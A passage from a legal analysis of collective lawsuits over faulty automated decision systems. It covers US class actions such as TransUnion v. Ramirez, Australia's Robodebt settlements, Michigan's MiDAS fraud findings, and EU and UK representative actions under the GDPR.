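After the verdict, the judge estimated that any individual hearings would take two weeks, with several magistrate judges sharing the work. The parties settled before that estimate was tested. Claim Depot's *State Farm Arkansas Total Loss Claims Settlement* puts the fund at $15,583,700, from which eligible owners who filed a claim would receive 68% of their deduction, or an estimated $489 on average. The judge preliminarily approved the settlement in March 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). State Farm denies the allegations.

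### The terrorist alerts in TransUnion v. Ramirez

In the car cases, the court would have to learn who had lost money. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, everyone in the class had the same false alert in their file, but most could not recover damages.

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a California dealership in 2011, and staff told him his name was on a government "terrorist list" (Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as* (2021)). His wife bought the car in her own name. The credit bureau TransUnion had been checking consumers against the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to the court's summary, reproduced by Severson & Werson, its software compared only first and last names and labeled anyone whose name matched as a "potential match".

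Ramirez sued under the accuracy rule of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The class consisted of 8,185 people who had received a letter about such a match within a six-month period. Each had a name that resembled one on a list, and the program had checked nothing else. The claim didn't require them to share a race, religion or any other protected characteristic. The jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 for the violations and over $6,000 in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the total from about $60 million to $40 million.

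In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award. To recover damages in federal court, every class member must have "standing", which requires a concrete injury. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 members to businesses during the period in question, and the Court compared their injury to defamation. For the other 6,332, the false alert had stayed in TransUnion's files. The majority compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that being told you may be a terrorist is obviously harmful.

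The ruling could greatly shrink the broad class in the hiring example. The tool accepted nearly 90,000 of the 100,000 applicants, and those it accepted may have suffered no concrete harm from the skipped procedure. If only the 10,035 wrongly rejected applicants had standing, the potential damages would fall from $10–100 million to about $1–10 million. State courts set their own rules on standing, so a similar claim might do better there.

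### Can a class include people who were not harmed?

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court decided who can receive damages, but not whether a court may certify a class before removing the people who can't. The Court agreed to consider a closely related question in a case against the testing company Labcorp, whose check-in kiosks blind patients could not use without help. California law provides at least $4,000 per violation, and potential damages were as high as $500 million a year. Labcorp argued that the class included blind patients who preferred the front desk and would never have used a kiosk.

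In June 2025, the Supreme Court dismissed *Laboratory Corp. of America Holdings v. Davis* without deciding whether a damages class can include uninjured members. Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented. He would have held that it can't, because uninjured members don't share an injury with the rest. He warned that oversized classes can force companies to settle weak claims, and that customers and workers then bear the cost. The Ninth Circuit allows a class that may include more than a trivial number of uninjured people. Some other courts have suggested that a few are acceptable if the court has a practical way to remove them.

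A strict rule would be hard on people harmed by an opaque system, since they may need the company's records to find out which of them it harmed. A court could avoid much of the unfairness to defendants by certifying the class provisionally, ordering the company to produce its records, and removing uninjured members before awarding any money. This works if the records show who was injured, as TransUnion's did for the 1,853 people whose reports it had sent out. State Farm's records would not show which of 90,000 cars were worth more than it paid.

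A class can also be too small once its uninjured members are excluded. Judge John Bush, who joined the majority in *Clippinger*, wrote separately that courts should count only members with standing when deciding whether a class is large enough. In the hiring example, the narrow class of 40 would fall to about 35 if the court left out those who would have lost their chance anyway.

### Proof by statistics

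In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers use an average to prove claims that differed from person to person. More than 3,000 workers at a pork plant in Iowa said Tyson had not paid them for all the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so an expert used 744 video recordings to estimate an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. The workers added these averages to each person's recorded hours to show who had worked unpaid overtime, and the jury awarded $2.9 million.

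The Court held that a class can use such a sample if each member could have relied on it in an individual suit. A single Tyson worker could have, because the employer had not kept the records that would have been better evidence. In *Dukes*, the Court had refused to let the women try a sample of claims against Wal-Mart and apply the average result to everyone else. A woman suing alone could not have proved what her own manager did by showing what other managers had done.

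By this test, the 40 rejected applicants have a fairly good argument. Each of them could use the same error rates in her own suit, since one tool assessed them all. If qualified people with her features face a wrongful rejection rate *r*, and the ordinary rate is 10%, then:

chance that the fault made the difference = (*r* − 0.10) ÷ *r*

At a rate of 80%, this gives the seven in eight mentioned earlier, well above the "more likely than not" standard that usually applies in civil cases. All 40 might therefore win, including the five or so the fault did not harm. At a rate of 18%, the probability is only 44%, and none of them would win on the numbers alone, even though nearly half of the rejected applicants lost their chance because of the fault. This kind of statistical proof suits severe faults, but people harmed by a milder one may recover nothing. Some judges are also reluctant to decide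 an individual's case on statistics alone.

### Letting a model answer the individual questions

The legal scholar Peter Salib proposed another solution in *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (2022). People would decide the disputed individual question for a sample of class members. A model trained on those decisions would then use each remaining member's evidence to predict what a jury would conclude. Because one model would assess everyone, the parties could argue about its accuracy once, and individual questions would no longer make the trial unmanageable.

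This is more precise than applying an average, since Eli could receive nothing and Farah could receive more than Dana. It would also cost far less than 90,000 trials. The obvious legal objection, which defeated Clippinger's formula, is that a defendant may insist on its right to present evidence the model doesn't use and to have an actual jury weigh it.

The proposal is also particularly weak when the class consists of unusual people. If jurors decided a sample of 500 claims, there would be about a 78% chance that it included nobody from a group that makes up 0.05% of the class. The model could then misjudge the whole group for the same reason the original system did. Predictive multiplicity is also a problem, because equally accurate models of the jury would award money to different people. Salib's method seems best suited to numerous, fairly similar claims, with a human decision available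 to anyone who disputes the model's answer.

### Rerunning a corrected system

If a company has kept the system's inputs, it can also rerun every past case through a corrected version and see whose result changes. Whether this proves who was harmed depends on how the parties define "corrected."

The method works best when a fact outside the system determines the answer. TransUnion, for instance, could have rerun its name matches with dates of birth and cleared almost anyone whose date differed from that of the person on the list. The method also works when the law prohibits a specific step, as in Washington State. The court then needs only to remove the forbidden deduction, whether or not the remaining calculation gives the perfect price.

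When the right answer is disputed, rerunning the system replaces one contestable judgment with another. Suppose experts build eight corrected versions of the hiring tool that are equally accurate. Each accepts 35 of the 40 rejected applicants and rejects a different five, with no overlap, so every applicant is rejected by exactly one tool. The employer could then tell each of the 40 that one of these equally accurate tools would have rejected her.

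The eight tools together are still useful evidence. Seven of them accept each applicant, so a court that considered all eight could find that each applicant probably lost her chance because of the fault. To keep either side from choosing a tool for its results, the judge could have both sides agree on the accuracy standard and the training data before anyone reruns the cases. Even then, the results would show only who should have passed the screening, not who would have got the job.

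### Classes with a narrower aim

Rule 23 lets a court certify a class for particular issues and leave the rest to individual suits. Courts disagree about when this is allowed. The Fifth Circuit has required the whole claim to satisfy predominance first. But in 2018, the Sixth Circuit approved issue classes for residents of Dayton, Ohio, whose homes were above polluted groundwater.

With an issue class, a court could decide once whether State Farm's deduction reflected the market, or whether a hiring tool mishandles a certain combination of features. The members would share the cost of the expert, but each would then need to prove her own loss. That may be worthwhile for a homeowner with a large claim, but a car owner who lost $600 would have to find old paperwork, get a valuation and probably face the insurer without a lawyer. Judge Bush doubted that many class members would do this even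 for a few thousand dollars.

A class that seeks only an injunction doesn't have to satisfy predominance, since a court can order a company to stop using a faulty formula without deciding whom it harmed. The Sixth Circuit left this possibility open by assuming that the accuracy of the deduction was a common question. But an injunction would not pay anyone for past losses, and it requires an ongoing practice. State Farm stopped using Audatex in October 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *State Farm Agrees to $15M Settlement for Underpaid Vehicle Claims* (2026), so an injunction against that deduction would now achieve little. This could happen in many cases because companies often replace their software.

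### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Many people give up the right to join a class action before anything goes wrong. An arbitration clause in a contract sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and a class waiver requires each person to proceed alone. The Supreme Court upheld such terms for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018).

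The U.S. Supreme Court has enforced a waiver of class arbitration even when an individual claim would cost more to prove than it was worth. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), merchants said that the necessary expert analysis would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while no merchant suing alone could recover more than $38,549. The majority held that the merchants' right to pursue a claim did not include a right to an affordable way of proving it. People harmed by a faulty algorithm often have claims that would also cost more to prove than they could recover.

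A job applicant may not have signed a contract with the vendor that scored her, but an employer can put an arbitration clause in its online application form. Judge Bush suggested that insurers might add arbitration clauses and class waivers to their policies if courts allowed class actions like Clippinger's. These terms don't bind public agencies, which can still sue on their own authority. Federal law also exempts some transport workers.

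Lawyers have also used arbitration clauses against companies by filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant the company had to pay millions of dollars in fees. Mass filings put pressure on a company to settle, but the lawyers have to find and sign up each claimant individually.

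## Collective claims against governments and in Europe

State Farm's customers in Tennessee could not sue together because a court would have had to value each car. People whom Australia and Michigan wrongly accused of taking too much in benefits had equally varied circumstances, yet they recovered money as a group. They mainly challenged the government's procedure, which a court could examine without first working out what each person should have received.

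### Robodebt and income averaging

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The scheme spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

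Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then gets no shifts and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She reports everything correctly. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| While she was on the benefit | Actual figures | After averaging |
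|---|---|---|
| Pay per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, but the wrong one for people whose pay varies, such as casual workers, fruit pickers and students with holiday jobs. These people do not necessarily share a protected characteristic.

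When the figures didn't match, the person had to explain why, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If she didn't, the government declared a debt and could take the money from her future benefits, tax refund or bank account. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

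### Why individual reviews did not stop it

Some people challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members ruled many times that averaging could not establish a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case. The rulings did little to help others with the same problem, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and the government did not appeal to the level where they would have become public.

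In 2014, lawyers in the government's own social services department warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary. Ministers expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, which gave them a strong financial reason not to examine the scheme closely.

Test cases had more effect, though the government could avoid a ruling by conceding to the plaintiff. It wiped the debt of Madeleine Masterton, an early plaintiff, which left the court with little to decide. A second plaintiff, Deanna Amato, continued her case with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no valid basis, and the Federal Court declared the same. That month, the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and other recipients began a class action.

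The class members argued that the government had unjustly enriched itself and been negligent. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The A$112 million included legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, and the government promised not to pursue certain people's invalid debts.

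### The second Robodebt settlement

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and released thousands of documents, many of which the class's lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, the class would have had to show that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and had a similar state of mind about the harm. In 2024, two class members sought to appeal against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a new one.

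The Robodebt appeal settlement provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier payments. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Most of the increase probably reflects evidence that a public inquiry uncovered. People harmed by a private company's software can rarely count on such an inquiry.

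The Robodebt settlement accounts for individual differences by letting people choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without further proof. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People whose debts the government calculated from their own pay information get nothing, even if a Robodebt letter had prompted them to supply it.

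About 116,000 people had registered by the time Justice Beach approved the settlement in June 2026, far fewer than the 433,000 who received unlawful debts. One objector pointed out that the first settlement had not required registration, and that poor and vulnerable people were the least likely to realize they now had to register. Individual attention is also expensive. The scheme's administrator can spend up to A$60 million, or roughly A$500 per registered person.

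Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the administrator expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028. Caulfield's (2026) *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* reports that Omni Bridgeway, which helped fund the appeal, received approval for an A$35 million commission and has gone to an appeals court over its payout.

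### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The system looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records and sent questionnaires. It could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud, even if the person had stopped checking the online account where the questionnaire arrived. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a longer period, in this case three months. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount.

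Michigan later acknowledged that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases that no human reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false and was still checking others. This is stronger evidence than the reversal rates for health insurance appeals, because the state reviewed past findings whether or not people had challenged them.

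MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the unemployment agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. A separate lawsuit led the state to reverse findings and refund money. One of the lawyers expected more than 35,000 people to benefit.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015, claimants also sought damages. They argued that the state had seized their pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Due process is the constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes someone's property. The claimants did not have to explain why the software had flagged each of them.

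In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court let the claimants seek damages from the state, and a settlement followed (SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022)). The state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, who would get back more than it had wrongly taken from them (Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024)). That averages about $6,700 each before any legal fees. A judge gave final approval in January 2024.

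The 3,000 people are less than a tenth of those the agency thought MiDAS had affected. The judge congratulated the lawyers on winning full compensation for everyone they could represent "given the limitations" that the state's Supreme Court had set. One limitation was that people had to give notice of a claim within six months. In 2019 the court ruled that the six months began when a person's property was seized, so many people had probably missed the deadline before they learned that the software was at fault.

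### Which lessons apply to learned models

Robodebt and MiDAS relied largely on rules that people had written, so nobody had to discover the rules by testing a model trained on past cases. Once lawyers knew that Robodebt averaged people's income, they could describe the fault in a sentence and recalculate a debt from payslips. The hiring tool's fault is much harder to describe, and no comparable record shows whether an applicant would have done the job well. A mistake that affects 50 people may also produce none of the tribunal cases and news stories that follow one affecting 433,000.

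The legal arguments don't depend on the type of software. Australian law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight. A learned model might estimate that income better than averaging does, but the government would still need a legal basis for treating an estimate as a debt. A state must also give people a fair chance to respond to an accusation, whether it came from a fixed rule or a trained model. Someone with a rare combination of traits could benefit from either claim without knowing that her combination was rare.

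Employers and lenders don't have the same duties as governments, so applicants they reject would need a statute that requires a particular procedure. In Europe, the most likely one is the GDPR.

### Non-profit organizations under the GDPR

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorize a non-profit body active in data protection to complain to a regulator or go to court for her. The body can also claim compensation on her behalf if national law allows it. EU countries may let such bodies act without anyone's authorization, though not to claim compensation. In a 2022 case between Meta and a German consumer federation, the EU's Court of Justice held that a body acting without authorization can describe a category of people instead of identifying a particular person whose rights the company violated.

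In 2020 a French human rights association filed an authorized complaint about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for making automated decisions about its drivers, the French regulator CNIL announced in *Automated decisions* (2026). A small group of drivers therefore started a case about practices across a whole platform, but it took six years. A regulator's fine also doesn't compensate anyone, so drivers who want damages need a separate claim.

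### The Representative Actions Directive

Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has required every member state to let approved organizations sue businesses on behalf of consumers. These organizations can sue over violations of listed EU laws, including the GDPR and, more recently, the AI Act.

An organization can ask for an injunction without signing up any consumers. It doesn't have to show that any consumer lost money or that the business was careless. If it seeks compensation, the rules on who is included depend on the country. Germany and Austria require consumers to opt in. Portugal includes everyone who doesn't opt out, and the Netherlands generally does the same for its own residents. Belgium lets the judge choose between opt-in and opt-out. Under the directive, consumers who live in another country have to opt in whichever system applies.

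An opt-out case can include people who don't know that a system harmed them, whereas an opt-in case includes them only if publicity reaches them and they recognize themselves in it. Even an opt-out claim may not compensate them if they have to apply for their share of the money, as the Robodebt registrations suggest.

The directive protects consumers, so it suits people whom a lender or phone company has turned down better than rejected job applicants.

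### The Austrian claim over credit scores

In June 2026 the Austrian privacy organization noyb used the directive against CRIF, a credit reference agency whose scores help banks, energy suppliers and phone companies decide which customers to accept. According to noyb's *Secret scoring*, CRIF has no financial information about 90% of the people in its database and scores them mainly by address, sex and age. So a reliable payer could get a poor score because of where she lives.

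The organization has asked for an injunction on behalf of everyone affected, which also stops the time limit on their other claims from running. It plans to follow this with a separate action for damages, which people must join individually. It expects about €500 for each person and would deduct a €39 participation fee only if the case succeeds.

CRIF says it has a legitimate interest in the data and that its scores do not decide whether a company accepts someone. Whether the second argument holds may depend on how heavily CRIF's customers rely on the scores, which is the test the EU court applied in its SCHUFA ruling.

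Austria's Supreme Court has already helped the claim by holding, in unrelated cases, that CRIF may not collect data from address publishers that hold it for marketing. The rulings, which noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reported in September, came before the first hearing on the injunction. They concern where CRIF gets its data, not whether its scores are accurate, but a company that loses the data may also have to stop producing the scores. An argument about the source of the data may be easier to win for someone who can't prove that her score is wrong.

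The organization also accuses SCHUFA of keeping data it should have deleted. In August 2026, the organization was still collecting expressions of interest, according to PPC Land's *SCHUFA faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers*. SCHUFA says it will defend its practices in court if a class action follows (MLex's *Schufa defends controversial credit database despite Noyb allegations* (2026)).

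### The Dutch claim for Uber drivers

Workers can use Dutch law, which lets a foundation sue for people with similar interests whether or not they are consumers. WIE International, a non-profit foundation, is using it to bring the Uber drivers' claim over pay. The proposed class is anyone who has completed at least one trip as an Uber driver in any of seven countries since December 2020, so drivers can tell whether they belong without knowing how the algorithm treated them.

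The foundation challenges automated pay-setting and work allocation under Article 22 of the GDPR (TaxiPoint). It also alleges that Uber unlawfully trained its algorithm on drivers' past data (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*, 2026). Uber rejects the allegations.

As of September 2026, the case had only been filed. Before considering the merits, a Dutch court checks whether the foundation is sufficiently representative and independent of its funder. Drivers who live outside the Netherlands normally have to opt in. It is also unsettled whether anyone can seek GDPR damages for people who have not authorized the claim, since Article 80 requires authorization for compensation claims.

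### What counts as damage

The GDPR allows compensation for non-material damage, such as distress, as well as for lost money. The leading case concerns an algorithmic group. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's likely political preferences from social and demographic data. One man, upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, sought €1,000. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that he had to prove a breach of the regulation, damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage did not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

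Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its courts are considering the same question. A pension administrator sent the annual statements of 432 current and former police officers to out-of-date addresses. Only 14 had an arguable case that someone had opened the envelope and read the statement, and the High Court struck out the other claims. The Court of Appeal revived those claims in *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025).

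Under that judgment, a fear of misuse can count as damage if it is objectively well founded and results from the breach, even if the harm is modest, as Legal Futures' *The future of data protection claims after Farley* explains. The administrator appealed, arguing that the harm must reach a threshold of seriousness. The Supreme Court heard the case on 7 and 8 October 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited*. It had not ruled by late November.

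A low threshold would help people with small losses, but their losses would still differ. Two applicants could receive the same unlawful automated rejection, and one might lose sleep over it while the other had already accepted a better job.

### Lloyd v Google and the "same interest" test

This difficulty defeated the best-known British attempt at a mass data claim. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, alleged that Google had secretly tracked about 4 million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. Britain has a full class action system only for competition law, so he used an old procedure that lets one person represent others with the "same interest" in a claim. The people represented do not have to sign up or even know about the case. He suggested damages of £750 per user, about £3 billion in total.

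The UK Supreme Court's *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021) gives two reasons why the claim against Google failed. First, the data protection law then in force compensated people for financial loss or distress, but not for the breach itself. Second, each person had to prove what Google had unlawfully done with their data. Some users had spent hours online and revealed sensitive facts about themselves, while others had hardly used the internet.

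Because Lloyd sought the same amount for everyone without examining individuals, the court could assume only what was true of every member. His claim therefore depended on the case of the least affected user, who might have visited a single website once, with no evidence that Google had used the information. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, did not think this enough for damages.

Lord Leggatt interpreted the "same interest" test itself much more generously. Members of the class can have different claims as long as advancing some members' claims does not harm others. A representative can recover damages if the loss is the same for everyone, as when a company wrongly charges each person a fixed fee. Alternatively, a court can first decide whether the company broke the law and leave damages to later individual claims. Lloyd could have used this two-stage approach, but the first stage would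 have earned nothing for the funder paying for his case.

Later decisions have been mixed. The Court of Appeal let Commission Recovery, a company set up to pursue such claims, represent clients of the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk. The firm had allegedly taken secret commissions for referring those clients to another company. A representative action can settle common issues even if the answers do not establish liability, according to Clarke Willmott's *Court of Appeal allows secret commissions claim to proceed*.

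In *Prismall v Google*, the Court of Appeal rejected a representative action on behalf of patients whose hospital records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind. The court accepted that some patients probably had good individual claims, but the patients did not all have the same interest (Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal dismisses representative action* (2025)). It also refused to let investors bring a representative action in *Wirral Council v Indivior*. Brick Court Chambers cites both cases to illustrate the difficulties of the procedure.

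People can also bring separate claims that a court manages together under a group litigation order. Blackstone Chambers explains that the claims need only raise "common or related issues", a much easier test to meet than the "same interest". But each person has to come forward, so the order helps those who already know they have a claim.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Must members be identified? | Must each person prove a loss? | Can the court order a change? |
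|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR claim with authorization | Yes | Yes, for compensation | Yes |
| GDPR claim without authorization, where national law allows it | No | No, but it can't bring compensation | Yes |
| EU consumer injunction | No | No | Yes |
| EU consumer claim for compensation | From the start if opt-in, otherwise usually before payment | Usually, unless the court can calculate losses in common | Only with an injunction as well |
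| UK representative action | No, if the class has a workable definition | Not for a declaration, but usually for damages | Yes, if the whole class is entitled to it |
| UK group litigation order | Yes | Yes, for compensation | Yes |

An injunction suits unidentified victims best because an organization can seek one before anybody knows who they are. A US class seeking an injunction has a similar advantage. But litigation funders need a share of the money recovered, and an injunction produces none. A non-profit such as noyb can still bring the case if it has donors or expects a later damages claim to cover its costs.

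A court order also may not require a better model, because courts usually order a business to stop breaking a particular rule. A lender ordered to offer human review, for example, could comply without changing its model.

Governments can also change a system without a court ordering them to. Australia abandoned averaging while conceding Amato's case, and Michigan announced in 2022 that it would spend $78 million to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. To get a court to make a private lender repair its model, an organization would need to show that the lender broke a rule about accuracy or testing. The AI Act contains such rules for credit scoring, but they don't apply until December 2027.
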